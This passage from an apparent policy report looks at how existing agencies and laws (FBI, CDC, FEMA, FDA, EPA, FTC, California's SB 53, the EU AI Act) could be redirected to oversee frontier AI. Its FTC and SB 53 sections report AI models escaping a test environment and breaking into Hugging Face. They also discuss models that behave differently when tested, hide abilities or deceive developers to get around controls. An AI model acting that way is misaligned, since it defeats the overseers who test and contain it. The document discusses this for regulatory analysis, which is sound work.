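The FBI did less of its other work, opening 62,782 criminal cases in 2000 and 34,451 in 2004. The number of agents on bank frauds below $100,000 fell from 111 to 20, and the inspector general concluded that no other agency had substantially filled the gap. The overall effect on crime-fighting is less clear. Only 5% to 9% of the state and local police forces that answered the inspector general's survey said the change had impaired their work in a given area, though officials complained more in interviews. GAO found the evidence inconclusive, partly because other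 federal agencies had picked up some of the work. Violent crime referrals to prosecutors from all federal agencies rose by 29% between 2001 and 2003.

A similar transfer at an AI regulator would leave some victims of biased software without an investigator, and there might be no other body to take their cases. A government may still think the transfer is justified, but it should consider the harm to these victims when deciding.

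Staff attitudes changed more slowly than their assignments. A year after the September 11 attacks, the FBI's second in command wrote that he was "amazed and astounded" that some field offices were still not putting counterterrorism first. An essay from the Hoover Institution says the FBI took two years just to plan its counterterrorism reforms. In 2005 President Bush forced the FBI to combine its intelligence and counterterrorism work in a National Security Branch, but the essay judged that this had not yet changed the traditional culture. In *Blame Game at the CIA*, published in The National Interest, Zegart similarly called such reforms "long on structure, short on culture". GAO's March 2004 testimony was more favorable, praising the commitment of the FBI's leaders and the involvement of its employees.

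It is hard to say who was right, because the figures on new cases and referrals show that agents spent their time on terrorism but not whether they were good at preventing attacks. Zegart's explanation of the original failure is also open to dispute. Dahl points out in *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind* that the 9/11 Commission put more weight on a general failure of imagination than on bureaucracy.

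After the first attack on the World Trade Center in 1993, the FBI and federal prosecutors caught and convicted many of those responsible. The 9/11 Commission also noted that this success made law enforcement look better prepared for terrorism than it was. Similarly, an AI regulator that wins its discrimination cases could lead ministers to believe it is better prepared for the risks of frontier models than it is.

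### From malaria control to the CDC

The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began in 1942 as Malaria Control in War Areas, an office that protected soldiers training in the malarial South. It soon took on the control of rats too, which carry typhus. Congress and the Public Health Service could have let it close after the war, as most wartime offices did. But Joseph Mountin, a Public Health Service physician, wanted it to work on more than malaria, according to Little's article for History.com. It reopened on 1 July 1946 as the Communicable Disease Center.

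CDC inherited resources that were mostly useful for killing mosquitoes. Its *Our History* says that it had fewer than 400 employees, that over half of them worked on malaria, and that entomologists and engineers held the key jobs. It had seven medical officers. Its early challenges included finding enough trucks, sprayers and shovels.

Yet the centre also had contacts and functions that a general disease agency could use. Its wartime predecessor had trained state and local health officials, so it already knew the people who would report outbreaks (CDC, 2021). *Development of Communicable Disease Center* (CDC, 1946), an article in the *CDC Bulletin*, announced that the centre would keep some of the malaria office's training and investigation functions and add communicable disease work that no federal service then provided.

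The centre hired epidemiologists, so its entomologists did not have to become doctors. In 1951 it founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service, partly out of fear of biological weapons during the Korean War, to train young physicians to investigate outbreaks. Malaria was meanwhile disappearing from the United States, and CDC considers the country free of it from 1951. Because malaria work was ending just as the new work needed its money and posts, few people had reason to fight over them.

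The CDC is probably the best case for redirection, but it took about five years to acquire the specialists it later became known for. A government with two years of warning would have had an office in Atlanta, good relations with state health departments and equipment for the agency's earlier work, but not yet those specialists.

### FEMA changes purpose twice

President Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 by merging civil defence offices with others that dealt with natural disasters. Through the 1980s it devoted much of its attention to preparing for nuclear war. It responded badly to Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and some members of Congress wanted to abolish it.

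James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, took over FEMA in 1993. With the Cold War over, he reorganised the agency around "all hazards", the idea that warning, evacuation, shelter and supplies are much the same job whether the cause is a flood or a bomb. FEMA earned much praise for its response to the Midwestern floods that summer and the Northridge earthquake in California the following January.

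FEMA moved from preparing for a rare catastrophe to handling common disasters, the opposite of what a government worried about catastrophic AI would want. Its new target was also easier to measure, because anyone can see whether water and tents arrive after a hurricane, while nobody could tell in 1985 whether FEMA was ready for a nuclear war.

The second change moved attention back toward rare attacks. In June 2002 President Bush proposed merging 22 agencies, including FEMA, into a Department of Homeland Security whose main purpose was to protect against terrorism. A House committee voted to keep FEMA out, but Republican leaders had a special panel write the final bill and overrule such votes. Zegart's account gives a sense of how distracting the merger was. The new department had 170,000 employees, 22 human resources centres and more than 80 financial management applications.

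FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security in March 2003. Experienced managers left, and other parts of the department took over grants that had helped states prepare for disasters. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. FEMA's slow response became a national scandal.

FEMA's move to Homeland Security was not the only cause of the Hurricane Katrina disaster. The levees in New Orleans failed, state and local officials made mistakes, and FEMA's director had little experience of disasters. Still, the case shows that a redirection can achieve its aim and leave a country worse off. FEMA's new department paid more attention to terrorism, but a hurricane struck before another major terrorist attack did.

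### What the successes had in common

In both successes, the new work resembled the old. The CDC went from one infectious disease to many, and FEMA in the 1990s went from one cause of mass emergency to many. The FBI had to go from solving crimes to preventing them, and its skill at solving them got in the way. Changing the type of work can be harder than changing its subject. An FBI agent who moved from drug dealers to kidnappers would still have been looking for someone to arrest.

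The CDC also had an old task that was going away, and FEMA's nuclear planning lost much of its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. But the FBI still had drug dealing and bank robbery to deal with after 2001, and FEMA still had hurricanes after 2003. Discrimination by software will presumably continue too, so in this respect an AI regulator is more like the FBI than the CDC.

Both successes also had leaders who wanted the new task and had some say over appointments. The FBI had such leaders in 1998 too, but its field offices kept control of the agents, and the reformers made little progress.

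These cases don't show how often redirecting an agency succeeds, because they are famous for going very well or very badly. An agency that changes its purpose without incident seldom gets an inquiry or a book. A Cato Institute review of Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail* describes three more agencies with conflicting duties, including the American regulator that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. All three are well-known failures, so they help explain how such agencies fail but can't show how often they do.

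Four redirections would be too few to show how often redirection succeeds, even if they had been chosen at random. With two successes out of four, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The causes are also hard to separate. FEMA's director, the president and the world situation all changed within about a year, and any one of these changes might have been enough.

### Could AI auditors test for dangerous capabilities?

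Whether an AI regulator's old and new work would help each other depends a lot on how similar the skills they require are. The sign of k in the formula above represents whether they would.

An auditor checking hiring software for discrimination compares how often it passes applicants from different groups. If it passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.70. American regulators have long used four-fifths (0.80) as a rough threshold, so the employer would need to explain this result. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to get the data, choose the right groups to compare and know what the employer could lawfully say in its defence.

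A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do when someone capable tries hard to misuse it, so the average result matters much less. Suppose a model can find a serious software flaw in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success, and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A statistician from the discrimination unit could easily work this out. She would be less able to tell how good the attempts were, since a better prompt, better tools or further training might have raised the success rate from 5% to 50%.

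The tester also needs to know the subject. To judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, the tester has to know how people grow pathogens and where they usually go wrong. People with this knowledge mostly work in laboratories, defence ministries and intelligence agencies, and few consumer or privacy regulators have had reason to hire them.

Privacy regulators may already have some of the skills needed to test models for catastrophic risks. One way to check whether a model has memorised personal data is to attack it with prompts designed to extract the data, which is similar to how testers try to get around a model's refusals. Agencies that have done this, rather than only reviewing developers' paperwork, have staff who know how to make a model act against its developer's wishes.

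Product-safety regulators have a different advantage. Anyone testing for loss of control has to consider whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. That idea would be strange to someone who audits lending software but familiar to anyone who worked on vehicle emissions. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected official tests and cut emissions only during them. Volkswagen's engineers designed that behaviour, whereas an AI developer might not know that its model had acquired something similar. Still, inspectors who remember the case will not accept a clean test result without question.

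| Skill | Use in audits for bias, privacy or product faults | Use in tests for catastrophic risk | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Getting records, interviewing staff | Checking a developer's safety claims | Well |
| Statistics | Comparing error rates between groups | Estimating how often an attack works | Well |
| Attacking a model | Extracting personal data | Getting past refusals, finding hidden abilities | Partly, where the agency does it at all |
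| Building test environments | Simulating customers or applicants | Giving an AI agent tools and watching what it does | Partly |
| Subject knowledge | Employment law, medicine, product standards | Virology, chemistry, hacking, nuclear weapons | Badly, except for hacking |

The ratings in the last column are judgments based on the nature of the work, because no agency has yet moved enough people from one kind of testing to the other for anyone to measure the result.

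The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required member states to name national authorities by August 2025 and to give them permanent staff who understand AI, data, privacy, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety, and product standards. A tester of frontier models would most need the AI and cybersecurity knowledge. The list omits biology, chemistry and weapons, which makes sense because the act puts the European AI Office in charge of overseeing the largest models. But a national authority could meet its staffing duty in full and still have nobody who could judge a model's advice on nerve agents.

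Many authorities probably have few technical staff of any kind to move. In the nine jurisdictions where Schwab and colleagues found no body for evaluating AI, a government redirecting its AI staff would mostly be moving lawyers, inspectors and policy officials, who are useful but could not run evaluations of AI. Adding AI to the duties of dozens of older bodies does not create engineers either, and it may leave each body with one or two.

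Competition for specialists would get worse in an emergency, because every alarmed government would want the same people at once. The FBI faced a milder form of this problem. GAO testified in June 2004 that the FBI was competing with other agencies and the private sector for intelligence staff, and recommended looking at special pay and hiring powers. But the FBI could recruit from a recognised profession with several large employers, whereas far fewer people can test whether a frontier model would help with bioweapons.

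An existing regulator would therefore be a reasonable host for a small new team. It could supply investigators, statisticians, lawyers and payroll within months while the team recruited scientists from outside. The FBI's experience suggests that managers whose success depends on closing complaints should not control the team's promotions or how its members spend their time.

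## Legal powers: applying old mandates to new risks

A regulator can quickly reassign a statistician to work on frontier models, but the statistician cannot demand a developer's test results unless a law allows her agency to do so. An existing agency can get that authority in three ways. Officials can reinterpret a statute they already enforce to cover the new risk, the legislature can amend the statute, or the legislature or head of government can give the agency a new duty without changing its existing statute.

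Amending an existing law to cover a new risk puts that risk under the agency's existing inspections, approvals and penalties. A new duty, even if it is also created by statute, brings only the powers written into it, which may be little more than receiving reports from companies.

| Route | Who decides | How opponents can challenge it | How a later government can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | Agency heads, often on a president's order | By suing on the grounds that the statute does not reach so far, or that the agency skipped a required procedure | An agency head can withdraw a letter at once, but needs a new rulemaking to undo a formal rule |
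| Amendment | The legislature | On constitutional grounds only | It needs another statute, though officials can stop enforcing the law |
| New duty | The legislature, or the head of government by order | As for an amendment if a statute imposed it, or as for a reinterpretation if an order did | Whoever imposed it can withdraw it |

These are the American rules. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so an amendment is safer from litigation there.

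Reinterpreting an existing mandate is tempting because it doesn't require a vote in the legislature. Two American agencies have tried this, or been forced to, for very large new targets, and both ended up in the Supreme Court.

### Tobacco and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, which its statute defines partly by whether the maker intends them to affect the body. For decades the agency told Congress that this definition did not cover ordinary cigarettes. In 1996 it reversed its position, citing evidence that manufacturers meant nicotine to act on smokers' bodies. It concluded that nicotine was a drug and a cigarette was a device for delivering it, and issued a rule restricting the sale and advertising of tobacco to minors.

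In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court rejected this reading by five votes to four. The majority accepted that smoking was a grave threat to public health, but reasoned that if the statute applied, the FDA would have to ban cigarettes, because the statute forbids the sale of devices that nobody can show to be safe and the agency had itself found cigarettes dangerous. A ban would have conflicted with six tobacco laws that Congress had passed since 1965, all of which assumed that tobacco would stay on sale. The dissenters replied that nicotine plainly fitted the statute's definition and that the FDA could choose a milder remedy than a ban.

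Congress granted the power in June 2009, with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. It wrote a separate chapter for tobacco instead of adding it to the list of drugs, and gave the chapter its own test, which is whether a measure is appropriate for protecting public health. The act barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes. It also ordered the agency to reissue its 1996 rule almost unchanged, which the agency did in 2010, fourteen years after first issuing it.

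An agency that applies an old law to a new risk must also use that law's remedies. If a government regulated frontier models under a statute that requires proof of safety before sale, officials would have to ban every model or pretend that the evidence was good enough, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe.

### Greenhouse gases and the EPA

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit any air pollutant from new cars that the agency expects to endanger public health or welfare. Congress wrote the law in 1970 mainly with smog in mind. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the EPA to apply it to greenhouse gases, and in 2003 the agency refused, partly because of the tobacco decision.

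The Supreme Court overruled the EPA in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), again by five votes to four. It held that carbon dioxide fit the act's very broad definition of an air pollutant and told the agency to decide, from the science, whether the gas endangered people. The majority distinguished the case from tobacco because limits on car emissions would not amount to a ban on cars, and because the EPA could not point to any later law that conflicted with regulating those emissions. So outsiders can sometimes force an agency to reinterpret its powers against its leaders' wishes.

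In December 2009 the EPA formally determined that six greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. It set the first car standards based on this endangerment finding in 2010, eleven years after the petition.

Other parts of the act were poorly suited to greenhouse gases. One required factories and other large sources to hold an operating permit if they emitted more than 100 tons of a pollutant a year. That is a large amount of soot, but a big apartment building can emit that much carbon dioxide. The EPA calculated that applying this limit to greenhouse gases would raise the number of permit holders from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million, so it set the threshold for those gases at 100,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an agency may not replace a number that Congress wrote into a statute, even to avoid an absurd result.

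The EPA's most ambitious attempt was the Clean Power Plan of 2015. Earlier rules under the same little-used provision had based their limits on what an individual power plant could achieve by running more cleanly. The new plan set limits that the industry would meet largely by generating less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar. The EPA expected coal's share of American electricity to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, before it took effect, and ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that Congress had not given the agency the power to set limits this way.

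### Why stretching a statute has become harder

The Court decided *West Virginia* under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. A merely plausible reading of general words is not enough. The tobacco case was an early example. In *West Virginia*, the majority was suspicious because the EPA had found the power in an old, rarely used provision, Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme, and balancing the country's sources of electricity was outside the agency's usual expertise.

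Supporters of the doctrine want elected legislators to make the largest policy choices. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, argued that Congress uses broad words so that agencies can respond to problems it cannot foresee. Her argument is strong for technologies that change faster than Congress legislates, but six of the nine justices rejected it.

Two years later the court also ended the rule, set in the 1984 *Chevron* case, that judges must accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge of it. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves which reading is best. They may still learn from the agency's view, which the court said is especially useful if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has held it ever since. An agency that reads an old statute in a new way to address a new risk can hardly meet those conditions.

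*Loper Bright* still leaves agencies room to redirect their powers where Congress has expressly given them discretion. It may also make a successful reinterpretation last longer. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could often replace one reasonable reading of a statute with another, but once a court has settled the best reading, the next agency head has less freedom to change it.

The EPA is now testing the limits of that protection. On 12 February 2026 it repealed the endangerment finding, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, the agency argued mainly on legal grounds that the Clean Air Act does not allow vehicle standards meant to address global climate change, relying in part on *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright*. The doctrines that make it harder to extend a statute therefore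 also help a later government that wants to narrow it.

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued within a week. In March a coalition that included 24 states, ten cities and five counties filed a second case. Some of the challengers also asked the EPA to reconsider, and parties asked the court to delay the main written arguments until June while the agency considered the request. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), a post on a blog hostile to climate regulation, complained in mid-August that the court still had no schedule for those arguments. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reported that on 5 October the appeals court refused a request from a group of young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal. The standards are therefore gone while the case continues, though the challengers can still cite *Massachusetts v. EPA*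 as precedent.

### What American law already offers for frontier models

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024), by the legal research organisation the Institute for Law and AI, surveys the federal powers that could reach frontier models. It measures them against a full regime in which the government tracks and licenses AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. In short, existing law cannot support such a regime, but the institute deliberately searched widely and rated five sources of authority as promising.

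| Authority | Main purpose | Possible use on frontier models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Industrial supply for national defence | Demanding information on training and tests; steering scarce chips to firms that meet safety conditions | Nobody has used the power to allocate goods since the Cold War |
| Export rules | Keeping sensitive technology from rivals and terrorists | Licensing access to model weights | They generally exempt published software, and a ban on publishing might violate free speech |
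| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Economic sanctions | Making cloud companies check who their foreign customers are | It needs a foreign link and exempts "informational materials" |
| Federal procurement | Efficient government purchasing | Putting safety conditions in contracts | A company can refuse the money |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Fair trade and consumer protection | Suing over unsafe releases; studying the industry | It depends on harm to consumers |

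The institute also lists a 1934 communications law that lets the president, in an emergency, shut down certain devices that emit radio waves. The law's definition of these devices arguably covers most of the computers in a data centre, but no president has used this power.

When an official tries to redirect one of these laws, the more persuasively she argues that AI could cause a catastrophe, the more her opponents will invoke the major questions doctrine and say that the matter is too important to decide under an old statute. Strictly, the doctrine concerns how much power the agency claims, not how dangerous the technology is, so requiring a few companies to send reports is much safer in court than licensing the industry.

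The Biden administration's reporting rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024, was one of the safer uses of an old mandate. It relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information for national defence. The bureau had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Some conservatives objected that the act was about production, not restriction. The institute thought the objections legally weak but noted that a reporting duty with no end date was unusual.

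Winter and Bullock note that none of the companies the rule would have covered objected to its basic idea during the public comment period, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often. The rule still fell when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on the day he took office, and no court ever ruled on it. Even a sound legal interpretation can lapse when a new president takes office if it depends on an executive order.

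The export rules have since gone much further. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026 requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic switched the models off for all users.

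The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a company that a particular export needs a licence because of how someone might use it. The department can send one without publishing a rule or asking for comments, and it used the same kind of notice in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China and Russia. S&P Global (2026) reported that no other agency reviewed the order to Anthropic, and that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said no such review was needed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls and announced it on X, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

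That same month, the government asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the two actions together as a de facto licensing scheme. If so, the government created it in weeks from rules written mostly for hardware, weapons and software, far faster than the EPA or the FDA managed.

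But the legal basis is uncertain. As an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. The order took effect because Anthropic complied. A developer that had already published its weights could have done little to cut off access, and the rules would generally not have covered its model.

### Consumer protection and loss of control

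The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In 2024 the Institute for Law and AI saw little sign that the FTC wanted a broader role in AI safety. On 30 September 2026 the commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

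On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. They request documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a source quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The FTC also plans to make executives testify. The commission therefore did not need a new statute to ask about escaped models.

It is less clear what the FTC could do with the answers. A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that matters to consumers and is likely to mislead reasonable ones. The FTC has long treated a broken privacy policy as deception, and it could treat a broken safety policy the same way. If a developer tells customers that it tests its models only in sealed environments, and knows that the models keep getting out, the FTC has a familiar kind of case. State transparency laws help because they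 make developers publish promises that someone can later hold them to, though a developer that promises little is harder to accuse of deception.

A practice can be unfair even if the company broke no promise. To be unfair, it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC has used this test against companies with poor data security. Most of those cases ended in settlements requiring better practices and outside audits. In a few privacy and data cases, the FTC made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. The Institute for Law and AI suggests that similar settlements with AI developers could work as a stopgap.

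The FTC's authority over practices "likely" to cause injury is hard to apply to rare catastrophes. In 2016 the FTC ruled against LabMD, a medical testing company that had exposed a file on about 9,300 patients through file-sharing software. The commission reasoned that a practice can be likely to cause injury if the possible harm is large, even when its probability is low. A federal appeals court suspended the order and doubted that "likely" could include low-probability harm.

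Suppose releasing one model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people, and selling a faulty heater carries a 60% chance that ten people die. The expected death toll is 100 for the model and six for the heater. If "likely" means "probable", only selling the heater is unfair. Under the FTC's reading, both could be unfair, but the FTC would have to persuade judges who no longer defer to its interpretation.

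In 2018 the same court threw out the LabMD order for a different reason. The order told the company to run a reasonable security programme without specifying what it should stop doing, so no court could enforce it. An order telling an AI developer to keep reasonable control of its models would have the same defect. To write a better one, the FTC would need staff who know which safeguards work.

The law also requires that the people hurt be consumers. In the Hugging Face break-in, the direct victim was a company, although its users might qualify if the intrusion exposed their data. A public interest law group has sued OpenAI over the incident, calling it an unfair business practice that threatens the public. That argument would be weaker if a model hid its abilities from its developer during internal testing. This would be one of the clearest early warnings of a loss of control, but no consumer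 would have bought anything, been misled or suffered a loss.

The FTC could still learn about loss of control, because Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it require companies to provide information for an industry study without alleging wrongdoing. Its power to learn about loss of control is therefore much broader than its power to prevent it. The FTC's ability to fine companies is also limited, since it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, only for later breaches of an order.

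It is debatable whether the FTC has adopted a new target. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that AI firms are trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would block smaller competitors. He has also suggested that developers should be liable when cybersecurity tests they set up lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Both views are compatible with treating the break-ins as ordinary corporate negligence. An inquiry on those terms would still collect much of the evidence that a government worried about catastrophe needs, but it might stop once the FTC had a settlement over misleading marketing.

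### Frontier-model reports in old offices

California and New York wrote new duties for developers and assigned existing parts of the state government to receive reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sends reports of critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general enforces the law.

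The Office of Emergency Services coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It was an understandable choice to receive reports of AI incidents, because its warning centre runs day and night and already takes reports from companies that spill hazardous materials. The office also houses the state's cybersecurity centre, and would know whom to call if an AI system shut down a hospital network. But an emergency office mainly needs to know who is in danger and where to send help. A report that a model has been deceiving its developer would include no location or casualties, and specialists may need weeks to work out what it means.

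New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division. The governor then negotiated changes that created an office inside the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The department dates from 2011, when the state merged its banking and insurance regulators. Since 2017 it has required financial firms to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, and the RAISE Act gives AI developers the same deadline.

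A financial supervisor seems better suited to slow, technical problems, because its examiners deal with the same companies for years and routinely read confidential documents. But much of a bank supervisor's influence comes from its power over the bank's licence, and neither state's law creates a licence for frontier models. Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments in general can process detailed safety reports securely or make much use of them, and think the federal government should collect them instead.

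Even a duty written specifically for catastrophic risk can have the wrong trigger. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require harm to have occurred. Theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

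The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test of hacking skills, caused no reported injuries. It would be reportable only under the fourth heading, and a company's lawyers could dispute whether the models had deceived OpenAI or only got past its barriers. Near misses like this are probably the most useful incidents for a regulator to learn about.

SB 53's definition of a covered model raises a similar problem. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it reserves its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise thresholds based on the computing power used in training. They cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little computing power in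 training to reach such a threshold. They would rather cover any company that spends enough on AI research, whichever models it builds. SB 53's revenue test goes partway toward this, but it applies only to companies that have already trained a large enough model.

California's legislature passed SB 53 about a year after the governor vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, so a new duty can take less time to enact than the tobacco law did. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, giving outsiders their first chance to see how an emergency agency assesses them.

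## Adding frontier-model duties to a product-safety law: the EU AI Act

California and New York wrote new laws for frontier developers and had existing offices receive the reports. The European Union instead put its frontier-model duties into the AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had drafted to deal with unsafe and discriminatory products. This is probably the clearest case in AI policy of layering, which means adding new rules to old ones that stay in force. It counts as layering even though the act was still a bill when lawmakers added the duties, because the bill copied a method that the EU had long used for toys, lifts and medical devices, and the new duties had to fit that method.

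### A law about uses

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It classed a longer list as high-risk, including screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and keeping machinery safe. Companies selling systems for these uses would have to manage the systems' risks, test them on suitable data, keep records and make sure people could oversee them. They would then declare that the systems complied and attach the CE mark, which already appears on products such as toys. Most other AI would face few rules or none.

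Product-safety law depends on a product's intended purpose. The maker of a ladder states what it is for, and an inspector can judge whether it is safe for that use. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, since it can write a poem, rank job applicants and look for flaws in a bank's software. Under the 2021 proposal, the duties would have begun only when a company built the model into a product on the list, so nobody would have had to check the model itself.

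### How general-purpose models got into the act

The member states' governments, which legislate together in the Council, at first planned to leave general-purpose AI out of the act. Under a compromise text from November 2021, such systems were not covered just by being general-purpose. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed covering them. On 6 December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments agreed that general-purpose systems should meet some of the high-risk requirements if they might be put to high-risk uses.

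The version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 gave developers of "foundation models" their own duties, covering risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. A stricter tier for the most capable models emerged only that autumn, in the final negotiations between Parliament and the Council.

Supporters of the addition argued mainly that whoever trains a model controls it. The developer chooses the data and the design, and a small firm that builds a hiring tool on the model cannot undo those choices. The AI Now Institute, a research group, made this case in an April 2023 brief signed by more than fifty experts. The signatories warned against letting developers use a disclaimer to escape responsibility. Many of them worried more about discrimination than catastrophe, but their argument applies to both.

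Opponents relied on the original proposal's logic that risk comes from use, so the law should regulate uses. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" for the models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany also had companies to protect, notably Mistral and Aleph Alpha. By then Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting over the issue, and for some weeks the whole act, including its rules on discrimination, looked likely to fail.

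The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The deal included the binding duties Parliament sought and, for the three governments, a code of practice that companies could use to meet them. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

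### What the older law supplied and what it fixed

The bill gave the frontier duties a ready legal basis. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the single market functions, and the Commission had already argued that AI products needed common rules. The bill also defined "provider" to cover any company selling into the EU, wherever it is based. Parliament and the Council already had negotiating teams, and the European elections of June 2024 set a deadline that few wanted to miss.

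The older law gave the frontier duties a statute but hardly any inspectors. The 2021 plan relied on national authorities that inspect products, whereas the final act made the Commission alone responsible for supervising general-purpose models. By 2026, many of the national authorities were not ready anyway.

The new duties follow product law in attaching to models, so a company's size or the way it runs its research does not trigger them. The company-wide regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for is therefore hard to fit into such a law. The act defines systemic risk partly by its "significant impact on the Union market", which poorly describes the danger of an engineered pandemic, though the definition also mentions public health and safety. Its definition of a serious incident, written for finished AI systems, requires harm to people, property, infrastructure, the environment or rights.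 Like SB 53, the act barely covers near misses. The Commission can adjust some technical thresholds, but changing these core definitions takes new legislation.

The penalties also follow the older scale. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a company that breaks the rules for general-purpose AI faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a fault in high-risk hiring software, while the ceiling for a banned practice is 7%. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million for neglecting a catastrophic risk and up to €1.4 billion for scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database.

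Article 114 lets EU lawmakers improve how the internal market works, but it gives them no general power to regulate that market. The EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising for this reason in 2000. A rule about what a developer does with a model it never sells could be challenged on similar grounds.

### The AI Office

The Commission set up the European AI Office inside its digital department in 2024, largely by reorganising an existing directorate. The Commission's page *European AI Office* lists six units, a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs. One unit works on AI safety and another on regulation and compliance. The other four deal with robotics research, innovation policy, AI "for societal good" and health. The office therefore promotes AI as well as supervising it.

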